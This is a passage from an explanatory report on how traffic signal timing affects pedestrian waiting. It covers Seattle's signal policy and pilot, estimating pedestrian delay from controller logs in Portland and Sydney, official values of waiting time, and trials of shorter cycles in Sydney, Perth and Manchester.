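| Downtown and downtown neighbourhood | 50–90 | 90 | 36 seconds |
| Urban village neighbourhood and neighbourhood corridor | 60–100 | 120 | 50 seconds |
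| Urban village main street and urban centre connector | 60–120 | 150 | 65 seconds |
| Industrial access | 80–160 | 180 | 80 seconds |

Seattle Bike Blog (2020) had criticised the plan for allowing two-minute cycles in Seattle's densest neighbourhoods. With a 150-second cycle, the average wait exceeds 60 seconds, the level above which pedestrians are very likely to cross against the signal. Staff may also exceed the maximums for several reasons, including traffic volume, so a long queue could still justify a longer cycle.

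SDOT still accepted the factual claim it made in 2017. Emery and colleagues acknowledged that recall could delay everyone travelling along a corridor, including bus passengers and pedestrians, but judged the delay worthwhile. The policy allows exceptions where fewer than 25 pedestrians cross per hour, where recall would delay buses by more than 20 seconds per cycle, or where buttons keep the cycle at a quiet junction below 70 seconds. The 2017 argument is strongest in these places. SDOT had mainly changed how much delay to others it would accept in exchange for a guaranteed Walk.

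The policy also lowered the walking speed used to set crossing times from 3.5 to 3 feet per second. An 80-foot crossing now needs 27 seconds instead of 23, which helps slower walkers but can lengthen the cycle. SDOT said in its public announcement, *We've updated our traffic signal policy*, that the changes should not cause noticeable delays, which was more reassuring than the policy itself.

It is hard to say how much of this resulted from the complaints about Mercer. The July 2017 changes followed directly from them, and SDOT acknowledged learning from them before the Denny project. But the 2021 policy also reflected a citywide goal of ending traffic deaths, advice from disability advocates, and a new advisory group whose members represented freight as well as walking, cycling and buses. In Seattle, organised residents noticed the problem and journalists wrote about it, so we can't tell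 from this case how often similar settings elsewhere go unchallenged, or how often complaints lead to changes.

### The University District pilot

Seattle's next chance to measure pedestrian delay was a federally funded project around the University of Washington that aimed to make signals respond to all travellers. The final report, SDOT's *University of Washington Subarea Multimodal Integrated Corridor Mobility for All (MICMA)* (2025), reports that the city's central adaptive software was unreliable there whenever communications briefly failed. SDOT instead tested a system from the firm Q-Free that runs on the controllers at the junctions, and the number of signals in the project fell from 31 to 6.

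The test compared three weekdays with the system off and three with it on, in early April 2025. Average travel time on 15th Avenue NE fell by 6% northbound and 11% southbound, and reliability improved by 15% to 20%. Average delay per vehicle, including side streets, fell from 15.5 to 13.7 seconds. Including side streets is a useful addition, though three days in each condition is a small sample.

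SDOT had planned to check that pedestrian delay stayed the same, but the final report states that this "could not be measured in any meaningful way" because every signal in the area was on pedestrian recall. Recall guarantees only that Walk appears in every cycle. The wait still depends on the lengths of the cycle and the Walk interval, and adaptive control can change both. SDOT's monitoring software recorded cycle times, so staff could at least have estimated the effect. Pedestrians may even have waited less, if the cycles got shorter.

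Buses were faster in six of ten comparisons and slower in four, with changes ranging from 35 seconds faster to 40 seconds slower. SDOT suggested that varying time at bus stops caused the mixed results. The largest increase, for southbound buses in the morning, may be a copying error, because the results give exactly 124.4 seconds for both directions in that period with the system on.

SDOT calculated that benefits were 29 times the costs over five years and 37 times over ten, counting only people in cars and trucks, who saved an estimated 251 person-hours each weekday. If 10,000 pedestrians a day had each waited 10 seconds longer, they would have lost 28 hours, so including them would probably not have reversed the result. But it would have shown whether some of the time saved in vehicles came from making pedestrians wait longer. SDOT's public summary, *University District Transportation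 Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025), listed only vehicle travel time and reliability as results of adaptive control.

The project also tried adjusting the signals to pedestrian crowds. At a junction beside a light rail station, cameras counted people over five minutes so that the controller could show a Walk signal in all directions more often in the next five. But adding these counts to the controller's other functions often sent the signals into flashing mode, and SDOT did not complete the test.

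SDOT's public summary nevertheless credits the project with informing a policy that now prioritises pedestrian recall citywide. The final report goes further, stating that recall had been shown to give more consistent crossings and fewer safety conflicts than dynamic detection. The pilot could not have established this, because the crowd-responsive signals never ran reliably enough for a comparison. The case for recall is simply that it gives people a Walk in every cycle without a camera count or a button press, though SDOT still has to decide how long that cycle should be.

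## Controller records: measuring the wait that sensors miss

Signal records like Seattle's can show more than cycle times. Many controllers log the time of each green, each Walk signal and each press of a crossing button. Working out people's waits from such a log is hard because the button normally registers only the first request. If one person presses it and waits a minute, the log shows a press followed 60 seconds later by a Walk signal. If 30 more people turn up during that minute, the log looks the same, but the total wait rises from 1 person-minute to about 16.

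### Borrowing the bus log in Portland

Portland, Oregon, was the site of an early attempt to log pedestrians' waits. The city's controllers had no function for this, but they did record when a bus requested priority and when it got a green light. *Preliminary Development of Methods to Automatically Gather Bicycle Counts and Pedestrian Delay* (Kothuri, Reynolds and colleagues, 2012) describes reprogramming controllers to log a button press as if it were a bus's priority request. In one entry from July 2011, someone pressed a button on 82nd Avenue at 17:57:38 and got a Walk signal at 17:58:29, a wait of 51 seconds.

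The bus log could hold only one request at a time, so it missed some presses. A second method grouped waits as under 20 seconds, 20 to 40, or over 40, and stored the tallies in slots meant for vehicle counts. It caught more presses but could give only a range for the average. At Tillamook Street, the average wait per press was 38 seconds in the bus log, and the range from the tallies was 24 to 57 seconds. The bus log's averages at two other junctions were 38 and 50 seconds.

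Kothuri and colleagues described their delay figures as a lower bound because they did not know how many people were waiting for each button press. The figures are a lower bound on total waiting, but the average wait per person could be shorter than the average per press, because people who arrive after the press wait less than the person who pressed the button. To calculate total waiting or the average per person, an analyst needs to know how many people arrived after each press, and when.

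### Estimating a crowd from one press

In a 2019 blog post, David Levinson, a transport researcher at the University of Sydney, proposed estimating this from the time to the first button press, which SCOOT uses to judge the general level of demand. *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency* (Levinson, 2026) uses that time to estimate how many people arrived and how long they waited.

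The clock starts when the "don't walk" signal begins to flash. If K is the number of cycles in which someone presses the button, the estimated arrival rate is

λ = K / (total time to the first press + total length of the waiting periods with no press)

Suppose a crossing shows a 10-second Walk in every 110-second cycle, so anyone who arrives in the other 100 seconds has to wait. Over ten cycles, someone presses the button in eight, on average 25 seconds after the Walk ends, and nobody presses it in the other two. The estimated arrival rate is 8 / (8 × 25 + 2 × 100) = 0.02 per second, or one arrival every 50 seconds. Leaving out the two empty cycles would double the estimate by ignoring the longest gaps. Over the full 1,100 seconds, the estimated rate gives 22 arrivals, compared with 8 recorded presses.

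The total wait in a cycle then follows from R, the time between the first press and the next Walk signal:

D = R + λR² / 2

The first person waits R seconds. About λR more people arrive during that time, and they wait R / 2 seconds on average. If R is 75 seconds, the later arrivals wait about 56 seconds in total, so D is about 131 seconds, of which the log alone would record only the first person's 75.

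These formulas assume that people arrive one at a time, at random and at a steady rate, and that the first to arrive always presses the button. In practice, people often arrive together and many never press it. The method therefore multiplies its results by correction factors based on observations of real crossings.

### Checking the estimates against observed pedestrians

The main correction comes from second-by-second observations at 11 Sydney junctions around midday in August 2022. They cover 1,744 pedestrians over 14 hours, in 14 cases that each track one crossing direction at one junction. The formula gave only 806 arrivals. On average across the 14 cases, the true count was 2.202 times the estimate. Six hour-long video sessions at three other junctions recorded 2,003 people and gave an average factor of 2.203.

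Levinson tested the method by predicting the count for each case from the average factor of all the others in the same dataset. The predictions were off by an average of 23.9% in the manual data and 22.4% in the video data. Errors at individual crossings partly cancel out, so totals are more reliable. Applying the manual factor to the video data gave 2,064 people, 3% too many. The method is therefore better suited to estimating waiting across a city than to ranking two nearby crossings.

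The close match between 2.202 and 2.203 is partly luck. Missing presses accounted for a factor of 1.44 in the manual data and 1.69 in the video data, and a smaller remaining error in the video data offset most of the difference. Factors for individual cases in the manual data ranged from 1.35 to 2.93.

A simpler method did about as well at counting people. According to the paper's *Supplemental Information* (Levinson), multiplying the number of presses by a constant gave an average error of 24.3% in the manual data. But the observers recorded 513 presses in 492 cycles, including repeat presses that a controller would normally not store. The main advantage of the timing method is that it also estimates how long people waited, which can't be worked out from the number of presses.

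How long people really wait also depends on whether they obey the signal. In the manual data, only 63 of 1,728 people crossed without waiting for Walk, which reduced the estimated waiting time by less than 4%. In the video data, 666 people crossed early. The average wait was 15.3 seconds, compared with 23.3 seconds if everyone had waited for Walk.

### One day of waiting in Sydney

*Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories* (Levinson, 2026) applies the method to records from 18 September 2018, eight months after Sydney shortened the maximum cycle in its city centre. After screening, 174 of 229 sites had usable records. The paper estimates 331,729 crossings, with a total wait of 3,671.5 hours if everyone waited for Walk, or 2,746.3 hours based on crossing behaviour observed elsewhere. A person who crossed several roads is counted each time, and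 the totals exclude hours without usable records.

In November 2026, *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?* (Levinson, 2026) compared pedestrians' waits with drivers' delays. At 168 junctions, pedestrians waited an estimated average of 29.8 seconds per crossing, based on observed crossing behaviour, and would have waited 39.8 seconds if everyone had waited for Walk. The average delay per vehicle was 10.4 seconds. The 29.8-second figure is the better estimate of time spent at the kerb, but the 39.8-second figure better describes the service the signals offered. If long waits lead more people to cross on red, the lower figure will make the signals look better than they are.

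The average pedestrian wait rises to 49.0 seconds if every junction counts equally, however many people use it, which suggests that busier crossings have shorter waits. The local council, the City of Sydney, wants a maximum wait of 45 seconds at any signal and a target of 30, according to its *City Submission to NSW Government Walkable NSW Discussion Paper* (2026). The median across junctions is 48.9 seconds, so the average wait exceeded 45 seconds at more than half of them.

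*Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data* (Levinson, 2026) explains that vehicles accounted for most of the total delay, even though each pedestrian waited nearly four times as long as each vehicle, because vehicles passed through about 14 times as often as pedestrians crossed. The average junction had 79 vehicle-hours of delay and 22 pedestrian-hours. Even if a controller counted every person's delay equally, there would therefore be strong reasons to limit drivers' delay.

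### Bringing Walk forward

The November paper also modelled a change that would bring the Walk signal forward to within 30 seconds of the first request. The phase before Walk kept its minimum length in the model, so the signal could not always meet the target. Across 95 eligible junctions, assuming everyone waits for Walk, pedestrians would save 440 hours and vehicles would lose 886.

The paper assumes 1.2 people per vehicle, so people in vehicles would lose about 1,063 hours. The break-even weight on pedestrian waiting is

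(886 × 1.2) / 440 ≈ 2.42

If everyone's time counted equally, the change would increase total delay by 623 person-hours. A second test, using seven days of records from 35 junctions, gave a break-even weight of 2.22.

The results vary widely between junctions. At 29 of the 95, both pedestrians and vehicles would save time, because showing Walk sooner can also give some vehicles an earlier green. If the model is right, the new timings there are better than the existing ones for any positive weights on pedestrian and vehicle delay. These junctions are the obvious places for a street trial, since the model predicts no overall loss to drivers.

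At the other 66 junctions, the change would save pedestrians time but delay vehicles. Their break-even weight must be higher than 2.42, because the overall figure includes the 29 junctions where vehicles save time. The median saving at these 66 is 0.274 pedestrian-hours for each vehicle-hour added, which implies a break-even weight of about 4.4. A city could therefore make the change only where the trade is favourable enough.

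### How firm is the break-even weight?

Levinson published the 2.42 and 2.22 in the table below. The other figures apply the same formula with one assumption changed.

| Assumption | Break-even weight |
|---|---|
| 95 junctions, one day, 1.2 people per vehicle | 2.42 |
| 35 junctions, seven days | 2.22 |
| 95 junctions, one person per vehicle | 2.01 |
| 95 junctions, with 1% of vehicles being buses carrying 20 people | 2.80 |
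| 95 junctions, with pedestrians saving a quarter less | 3.2 |

The bus example assumes that buses lose as much time as other vehicles, which may not hold where they share the pedestrians' phase.

The pedestrian saving may be smaller than 440 hours because people who already cross on red gain little time from an earlier Walk signal. Observed crossing behaviour reduces average pedestrian delay by about a quarter. If it reduced the saving by the same share, the break-even weight would be about 3.2. This estimate leaves out safety, which may improve if some people wait for the earlier Walk instead of crossing on red.

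The correction factors add further uncertainty. Depending on which observed case supplies them, the average pedestrian wait is between about 2.7 and 4.8 times the average vehicle delay. The break-even weight depends on total pedestrian waiting, and the average correction for that total in the manual data is 2.176. Resampling the 14 cases puts this average between 1.94 and 2.41. If the 440-hour saving varies in proportion to the correction, the break-even weight falls between about 2.2 and 2.7. This range does not account for the possibility that the observed crossings differ systematically from the 95 in the test.

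The test also holds the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles fixed. Shorter waits could encourage more walking, and longer waits for drivers could lead some to change route or travel at another time. The records date from 2018, before the pandemic, so traffic, walking and signal settings may all have changed. The result is a useful estimate of the change's effects in 2018, but current records and a street trial would give a better basis for a decision.

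Outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis with newer data. In a blog post with the same title as the November paper, Levinson (2026) provides the code and results but says the raw controller records remain restricted. The campaign group WalkSydney has also complained that data on signal phases is not public (*Why won’t Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?*, 2025). Transport for NSW could run the same calculation on recent records itself, at little cost compared with installing new sensors.

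### Which users automated reports cover

Many road authorities already use automated signal performance measures to turn controller logs into charts and statistics. Vehicle measures usually come first, as in the reporting manual from GDOT, Georgia's transport department, which opens with delay on each approach to a junction. A National Academies catalogue includes vehicle delay and queue length, but also pedestrian volumes and the timing of button presses relative to Walk signals.

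Stated objectives can cover more than the charts do. Another National Academies report lists minimising delay for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as an objective at individual junctions. For coordinated signals, the objective is to help priority movements flow smoothly. An authority could meet that objective with a good green wave while people waited longer to cross the road.

Pedestrian counts are becoming easier to produce. Utah State University researchers used continuous records of button presses to estimate how many people cross, and TREC's *Pedestrian Estimated Volumes From Push Button Actuations* documents an online tool that does the same. Levinson reports that estimates from such records at 90 Utah junctions differed from observed counts by an average of 3 pedestrians an hour. Analysts need these counts to convert delay per press into person delay, though the counts don't measure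 how long anyone waited.

In *Data-Driven Mobility Strategies for Multimodal Transportation*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested a method of estimating delay directly from controller records at four junctions in Pima County, Arizona, and reported an average error of 10%. Levinson's supplement gives an error of 10 seconds for a journal article by four of the same researchers, also covering four Arizona junctions. Ten seconds would be 25% of a 40-second wait, so the method may be less accurate than the 10% figure suggests. Wu and colleagues found that many pedestrians waited longer than accepted thresholds, and recommended that the authorities revise the signal timings.

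*Pedestrian Analytics* (Donegan, 2026) describes software that signal engineers for the Australian state of Victoria developed in 2024 to compare SCATS records before and after a timing change. The software shows the average time from a request to Walk, how often Walk appears and how long it lasts. It still averages delay per request, not per person, and a sticking button can distort the average.

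SCATS also does not record a request when Walk appears automatically, a setting called pedestrian recall. Crossings with this setting can therefore have no measured delay, even though they may be serving people better. The Victorian tool has an option to estimate the missing delay. It also shows how often Walk appears at different times of day, which can help engineers decide when to make it automatic. At one example site, Walk appeared in every cycle from 8:30 am to 3:30 pm.

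Cameras can partly replace this guesswork. De Kock's *SCATS Research and Development* describes a signal at Manly Wharf that extends Walk from 6 seconds to 9, 12 or 15 as the waiting area fills, reaching the longest setting when the area is 27% full. After the system went live in June 2025, the number of times people started to cross during the flashing red initially fell by 34%. That is encouraging for safety, but it does not measure how much waiting time people saved.

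Measuring delay for cyclists and bus passengers requires separate data. In Portland, sensors in cycle lanes missed some riders, partly because some rode outside the lane, and 15-minute counts were off by 14% to 15% on average. PAG (2025), a regional planning body in the Tucson area of Arizona, combines bus data with signal sensor data to report bus speed, reliability and punctuality alongside pedestrian volumes. An authority would also need passenger numbers to calculate person delay. Portland's bus log would still leave out passengers on punctual buses, because only late buses requested priority.

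## Surveys and official values: what a minute of waiting is worth

The earlier Walk signals modelled in Sydney would be worthwhile across all 95 junctions only if a minute of waiting on foot counted about 2.4 times as much as a minute of delay in a vehicle. Whether it should depends partly on how much people dislike waiting, which transport economists have studied for decades. Governments use their results when deciding which projects to fund.

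### How economists put a value on time

One method, revealed preference, uses choices people actually make. If a driver pays £5 for a toll road that saves 20 minutes, the time saved is worth at least £15 an hour to that driver. The other, stated preference, uses surveys with invented options. Someone might choose between a 5-minute wait followed by a 20-minute ride and a 2-minute wait followed by a 26-minute ride. Anyone who picks the second accepts 6 more minutes of riding to avoid 3 of waiting, so for that person a minute of waiting counts at least twice as much as a minute of riding. The average ratio across many such choices is the waiting multiplier.

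Both methods have weaknesses. People can answer a survey carelessly without consequence, while a driver on a toll road may be paying for comfort as well as speed. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts*, the UK government's appraisal rules of May 2025, calls revealed preference the most direct evidence but says that enough good data is hard to collect. The UK therefore bases its values of time on stated choices, using research completed in 2015.

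Saving a minute of waiting is usually valued more highly than saving a minute of moving because people find waiting more unpleasant. Vallyon and Turner (2011), in *Reducing pedestrian delay at traffic signals*, a study for New Zealand's transport agency, cite bad weather and exhaust fumes as reasons. They also found that after 20 to 30 seconds, pedestrians' frustration grows faster than the delay.

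### What the official rules say

The UK rules double the value of time spent waiting for public transport, and of time spent walking or cycling to reach it or to change between services. They have no explicit provision for waiting at crossings. A pedestrian waiting at a red signal on the way to a station could arguably qualify, because the wait is part of reaching the train, but someone walking all the way to work would not clearly qualify. According to the Department for Transport's *Updates to road freight values of travel time*, the revision planned for May 2026 concerned freight, so the doubling probably still applies.

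Newer evidence suggests that a multiplier of 2 is too high. Wardman, Murphy and Ojeda-Cabral (2026), in *Value of time multipliers for walk time, wait time, service headway*, analysed 2,872 multipliers of various kinds from 606 studies in 52 countries. People's actual choices almost always gave larger multipliers than their hypothetical choices in surveys. The results support reducing the multiplier for walking and waiting to 1.75 or 1.50, depending on which kind of evidence gets more weight. Most of the walking and waiting in these studies was part of a public transport trip, so the results may not apply to crossings.

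Australia's national transport guidelines (ATAP) include travel time multipliers in *M1 Public Transport*. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Options for reducing pedestrian delays at traffic signals* (2021) lists an ATAP value of A$14.99 an hour for journeys on foot, the same as for a car driver. But it also notes that ATAP suggests mostly excluding travel time when appraising walking and cycling projects.

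New Zealand's 2008 manual, which the Queensland guideline still quoted in 2021, valued an hour of non-work travel at NZ$7.80 for a driver and NZ$6.60 for a pedestrian. Ten years earlier the figures were NZ$7.00 and NZ$10.55. The value of a pedestrian's hour had therefore fallen from 1.5 times a driver's to 0.85 times. These values are for whole journeys and include nothing extra for waiting at a kerb.

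In Britain, *Estimating the benefits of active travel investment* says the department now accepts time savings for walking and cycling as valid benefits, but its appraisal tool cannot yet measure them easily. These savings are hard to value partly because people pay no fare to walk, so researchers have no everyday price to compare with the time saved.

### Comparing the values with 2.4

The table applies each weight to the Sydney change, which would save pedestrians 440 hours and cost people in vehicles about 1,063.

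| Basis for the weight | Weight on a pedestrian's time | Net result (weighted hours) |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, non-work trips, 2008 | 0.85 | Loss of 691 |
| Equal minutes; ATAP's hourly values | 1.00 | Loss of 623 |
| Wardman and colleagues, lower figure | 1.50 | Loss of 403 |
| Wardman and colleagues, higher figure | 1.75 | Loss of 293 |
| UK rule for public transport waits | 2.00 | Loss of 183 |
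| Top of the range that Vallyon and Turner found abroad | 3.00 | Gain of 257 |

A weight of 2 would justify the change at many of the 95 junctions, including the 29 where vehicles save time too, but none of the UK or Australasian values would justify it at every junction.

Even 2 may be too high, because the UK multiplier compares waiting with ordinary travel in a vehicle, while the Sydney figure compares it with drivers' delay, much of which they spend stopped at red lights. If drivers mind a minute at a red light 1.3 times as much as a minute of ordinary driving, a multiplier of 2 for pedestrians becomes a relative weight of about 1.5. Britain has no official figure for how much more drivers mind waiting at red lights than ordinary driving. In its 2017 update, the Department for Transport left out multipliers for driving in congestion, partly because some of them looked too high.

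The purpose of a trip, which a traffic signal cannot detect, can matter more than any of these multipliers. By New Zealand's 2008 values, a pedestrian's time on a work trip was worth 2.8 times a driver's time on a leisure trip, but a pedestrian's time on a leisure trip was worth only 0.28 times a driver's time on a work trip.

Levinson recommended weighting a pedestrian's time at least as heavily as a passenger car's, according to Streetsblog SF's *Making traffic signals fair for pedestrians* (2018). With 1.2 people per car, a pedestrian's time would count at least 1.2 times as much as a car occupant's. That is a modest minimum, but many signal systems have given pedestrians' time zero weight.

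### When people stop waiting

Pedestrians can also shorten their wait by crossing on red. In the Sydney video sessions, people who crossed before Walk avoided an average of 27 seconds of waiting, according to Levinson's figures. Vallyon and Turner describe a 1998 American study in which observed delay at 47 crossings was 31% lower than a model predicted. Some people had hurried to catch the signal and others had ignored it.

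Crossing on red is common in Britain. For *The effect of traffic signal strategies on the safety of pedestrians* (2009), Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues filmed 16 junctions and 6 other crossings for four hours each, and found that most pedestrians crossed on red in gaps in the traffic. They also cite an earlier study of a site in Wokingham with a 120-second cycle in the morning peak, where 42% to 92% of people did so.

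It is harder to show that long waits cause people to cross on red. Kennedy and colleagues reported trials at two crossings where new timings shortened the average wait, but just as many people crossed on red as before. When a junction at a third site switched to a more responsive control system, waits fell and far more people obeyed the signal. The researchers concluded that obedience depends mainly on the amount of traffic.

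Research at the University of Queensland, which the state's guideline summarises, found that pedestrians obeyed the signal most when the delay was 60 to 90 seconds. This seems to contradict the usual view that longer waits make people less likely to obey. Traffic may also explain this result, because long waits tend to occur at busy junctions, where pedestrians have few gaps to cross in and may have no choice but to obey.

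### The 30-second threshold

Road authorities often say that pedestrians lose patience after 30 seconds, and the City of Sydney has adopted 30 seconds as a target. Kennedy and colleagues credit the figure to a 2000 study by Wall that combined literature reviews, police records and video from various sites. The study suggested that people will normally wait up to 30 seconds, and that those who have waited more than 40 are increasingly tempted to cross on red.

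Kennedy and colleagues add that people who wait longer also have more chances to cross. Suppose a safe gap has a 2% chance of appearing in any given second, and everyone crosses at the first one. About 45% of people will cross within 30 seconds and 70% within 60, even though nobody has become less patient. A rising share of people crossing on red is therefore not by itself evidence of a threshold.

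Later publications add less support than their number suggests, because some repeat earlier findings. Vallyon and Turner cite a 2006 literature review and a 2007 paper that reports other people's studies. One of those studies found that 30 seconds was the longest that adults and children were willing to wait. In another, from London, 30–40% of pedestrians were annoyed by delays of 6 to 22 seconds and more than 70% by delays over 26 seconds. Queensland's guideline cites the New Zealand research and also reports that pedestrians in Christchurch considered 38 seconds reasonable, while those in Auckland accepted 90 because they saw delay as inevitable there.

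The evidence supports 30 seconds as a target for good service, since most people seem to be annoyed by then. It does not show that people start crossing on red at that point, so it gives cities no reason to expect a wait of 29 seconds to be much safer than one of 31.

### From delay to danger

If waiting makes some people cross on red, a longer cycle endangers pedestrians as well as delaying them. The danger may be greater where signals are coordinated, because a group of vehicles often arrives just after the pedestrian phase ends. Wall's study examined police records of 31 fatal and 68 serious pedestrian accidents at British signals and listed disobeying the signal among the main causes.

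Vallyon and Turner describe tests of pedestrian sensors in the 1990s. Two of the three sites had shorter waits and fewer near-collisions between pedestrians and vehicles. In Leeds, near-collisions fell by 18%. At the other site that improved, the share of people waiting more than 30 seconds fell from 28% to 18%, and near-collisions involving people crossing on red fell by 51%.

Near-collisions are far more common than injuries, and the link to injuries is weaker. Kennedy and colleagues found no link between any method of signal control and pedestrian casualties. Many of the accidents at their sites happened late at night, when some pedestrians had probably been drinking. They also pointed out that most adults can judge whether it is safe to cross.

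A rough calculation shows how much safety might add to the value of shorter waits. Pedestrian injuries and deaths cost New Zealand more than NZ$300 million in 2006, and people there cross the road about 2.4 billion times a year, so the average cost is about 12.5 cents per crossing. Thirty seconds of a pedestrian's time, at the 2008 non-work value, was worth 5.5 cents. If saving those 30 seconds also removed a tenth of the average risk, the benefit would rise by nearly a quarter. The true increase could be much smaller, because most casualties happen away from formal crossings.

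### The walking speed that crossings assume

In Britain, the time pedestrians get to finish crossing is based on a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second. Kennedy and colleagues say that 85% of pedestrians cross faster than this, and call the speed a good compromise between safety and efficiency.

A crossing speed of 1.2 metres per second is too fast for many older people. *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road* (Western, Withall and colleagues, 2025) used data from 1,110 people aged 65 or over with limited mobility who had joined two British exercise trials. Each person walked four metres indoors twice at a comfortable pace, and the researchers kept the faster result. Only 17 people (1.5%) reached 1.2 metres per second, and the average was 0.77. *Crossing the road in time* studied a broader sample of 10,249 people aged 60 and over in England and found that 10% of measured speeds were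 fast enough.

These results don't mean that nearly all older people run out of time. Western and colleagues calculate that crossing a 5-metre road at 1.2 metres per second takes 4.2 seconds, and treat this as the length of the green signal. But the 4.2 seconds normally come after the green man goes out. If the green man lasts 6 seconds, someone who starts as it appears has about 10 seconds to cross, and an average participant needs 6.5. People who start near the end of the green man can run out of time. People may also walk faster outdoors than in the test.

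The 85% figure has its own bias, because it counts only people who were crossing roads. It leaves out anyone who stays at home for fear of being caught halfway across, so a standard that deters slow walkers can appear to suit nearly everyone.

Western and colleagues propose assuming a walking speed of 0.7 metres per second. On a 10-metre road, that would add 6 seconds to the crossing time. If the cycle grew from 90 to 96 seconds as a result, the average wait with a 10-second Walk would rise by about 3 seconds for everyone on foot. Sensors that extend the crossing time only when somebody is still crossing would avoid most of that extra wait.

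### Who should set the weight?

Economists who rely on willingness to pay argue that the weight should come from travellers' own choices, so that officials can't favour the groups they like and the same values can apply to every project. Critics reply that people with higher incomes can pay more to save time. The Department for Transport accepts this, and normally uses national averages so that investment does not flow towards wealthier areas. Its *TAG Unit A4.2 Distributional Impact Appraisal* also requires analysts to report effects on different social groups separately. These corrections are sensible, but they are official decisions about whose time counts, as was the decision to leave out the congestion multipliers.

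Some engineers prefer to count everyone's minutes equally, which needs no survey and can improve on current practice. Vallyon and Turner simulated lunchtime traffic at three New Zealand junctions and found that new timings and other changes could cut the average delay per person from 52, 39 and 36 seconds to 31, 24 and 22. An economist would object that people clearly dislike waiting more than riding, so waiting should have a weight above 1. The engineer can answer that the evidence comes mainly from public transport trips, and that nobody has yet established a reliable figure for crossings.

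Planners often start from policy instead. They argue that willingness to pay reflects how people travel now, and a city may want more people to walk. Australia's Movement and Place framework, which Queensland's guideline applies, gives pedestrians priority in city centres and other places where many people walk. But this ranking doesn't specify how many minutes of drivers' time a pedestrian's minute is worth. Economists add that an appraisal should count health and safety as separate benefits, because including them in the weight on pedestrians' time too would count them twice.

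That objection is strong when a government chooses between projects, but weaker at a traffic signal, where the software may have no separate term for health or safety. A weight or a limit is then the only way to include them. A city could start with a weight of 2 for the unpleasantness of waiting and add 0.5 for safety and health, giving its reasons for each. With a weight of 2.5, the Sydney change would come out ahead by 37 hours.

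## Trials that gave priority to pedestrians, buses and cyclists

Cities have usually retimed their signals without first deciding how much weight to give pedestrians' time. They have shortened the cycle, changed which users get green by default, or let a late bus interrupt the usual plan, and then looked at the results. Most measured the gains to the favoured group more carefully than the losses to everyone else.

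### Central Sydney's shorter cycle

On 7 January 2018 Transport for NSW cut the maximum signal cycle in the core of Sydney's city centre from 110 to 90 seconds, then monitored the streets for three months. It kept its findings internal until 2025, when Jake Coppinger of the campaign group Better Streets obtained them through an information request. According to Better Streets, pedestrians' waits fell by at least 18% at every measured site and by up to 40% on some streets.

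The smaller figure is close to what the formula for mean wait predicts. Shortening the cycle from 110 to 90 seconds, an 18% cut, reduces the mean wait by roughly 18% at a crossing with a very short Walk interval and by 22% at one with a 10-second Walk. A 40% reduction would require either a Walk of about 43 seconds, which is possible alongside a long green, or some further change at the same crossing.

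Coppinger (2026), in *Submission for Walking and Cycling Improvements between South Eveleigh and Waterloo Metro*, reports that buses ran faster on most of the streets that Transport for NSW analysed. On one street they arrived an average of 3.6 minutes earlier. On another they ran slower, but were less than 50 seconds behind the timetable on average. The submission also reports "no measurable impacts on traffic operations".

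Shorter red lights alone can't explain a gain of 3.6 minutes. If buses reach each signal at random and have green for half the cycle, their mean wait falls from 13.75 seconds to 11.25. That saves 2.5 seconds per signal, so a bus would have to pass more than 80 signals to gain 3.6 minutes. Lighter traffic, a change in the road layout or better coordination between signals is a more likely cause. The monitoring began during the summer school holidays, when city traffic is usually light.

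### Did the traffic evaporate?

By the eighth week, the daily observation notes recorded that the "Network worked well" in both peaks. Better Streets took this as a sign of "traffic evaporation", the idea that some car trips disappear when roads have less capacity for cars.

The notes are weak evidence of traffic evaporation, because an observer can see that queues are short without knowing whether fewer people are driving. To show it, Transport for NSW would need vehicle counts from before and after the change, adjusted for the season. It would also need counts from surrounding streets, because drivers who take another route have not given up their trips. The agency may well have this data, since SCATS counts vehicles at its stop-line loops.

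A simpler explanation for the smooth running is that the junctions had spare capacity. With 12 seconds lost per cycle, shortening the cycle from 110 to 90 seconds reduces capacity by less than 3%, so any junction with slightly more slack than that could still handle the same number of cars. In the campaigners' favour, holiday traffic does not explain the notes from the eighth week, which fell around the start of March.

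The case against shorter cycles is strongest in heavy congestion, when Dixit told Duong they would make drivers inch forward more often but wait longer overall. Transport for NSW gives a similar warning in its SCATS training slides, and says trial and error is the best way to find a balance in a complex network. The 2018 change was such a trial. It suggests that 110 seconds was longer than central Sydney needed, but 90 seconds might work less well at a junction with long queues and several turning phases.

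In November 2018, the city's Lord Mayor asked the state to use 90-second cycles over a wider area, according to the encyclopedia article *Traffic signal operation in New South Wales*. Better Streets says the state has not extended them beyond the city centre, but the timings are not public, as WalkSydney has complained.

The City of Sydney now wants pedestrians to wait no more than 45 seconds. A 90-second cycle with a 10-second Walk still leaves some people waiting 80 seconds, so meeting that limit would require a 55-second cycle or a second Walk in each cycle. The council also wants people to spend no more than 15% of a walking journey at traffic lights. On a ten-minute trip, this allows 90 seconds of waiting, or about two and a half crossings at the 36-second average.

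### Perth and Manchester

Perth made a similar change, though its new maximum of 120 seconds was longer than Sydney's old one. The city and the state's road authority also added a second Walk signal to the cycle at some junctions. The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads reports that delay for people walking fell by 11% in the morning peak and 10% in the afternoon peak, while total travel time fell by 5%. It describes the effects on buses and general traffic as minimal but gives no separate figures for them.

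According to the Queensland guideline, less green time for vehicles can also create queues that reach back to the next junction and hold up buses, cyclists and freight as well as cars. A city that wants to help both pedestrians and bus passengers therefore has to watch the queues on its bus routes, unless the buses have their own lane.

In Manchester, the transport authority adjusted 48 signal installations in the city centre to give pedestrians more time. Local Transport Today's *Pedestrian signal trials 'positive'* (2020) reported that the authority used three techniques, including shorter cycles. The authority called the results positive and said the changes did not significantly affect vehicle flow.

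That is an operator's assessment of its own work, and a loss too small to notice at one junction can still add up across many. If 1,000 vehicles an hour passed each of the 48 installations and each vehicle lost 3 seconds, the total delay would be 40 vehicle-hours every hour. Small savings for pedestrians add up in the same way, so a fair comparison needs both totals.

### Letting traffic volume decide

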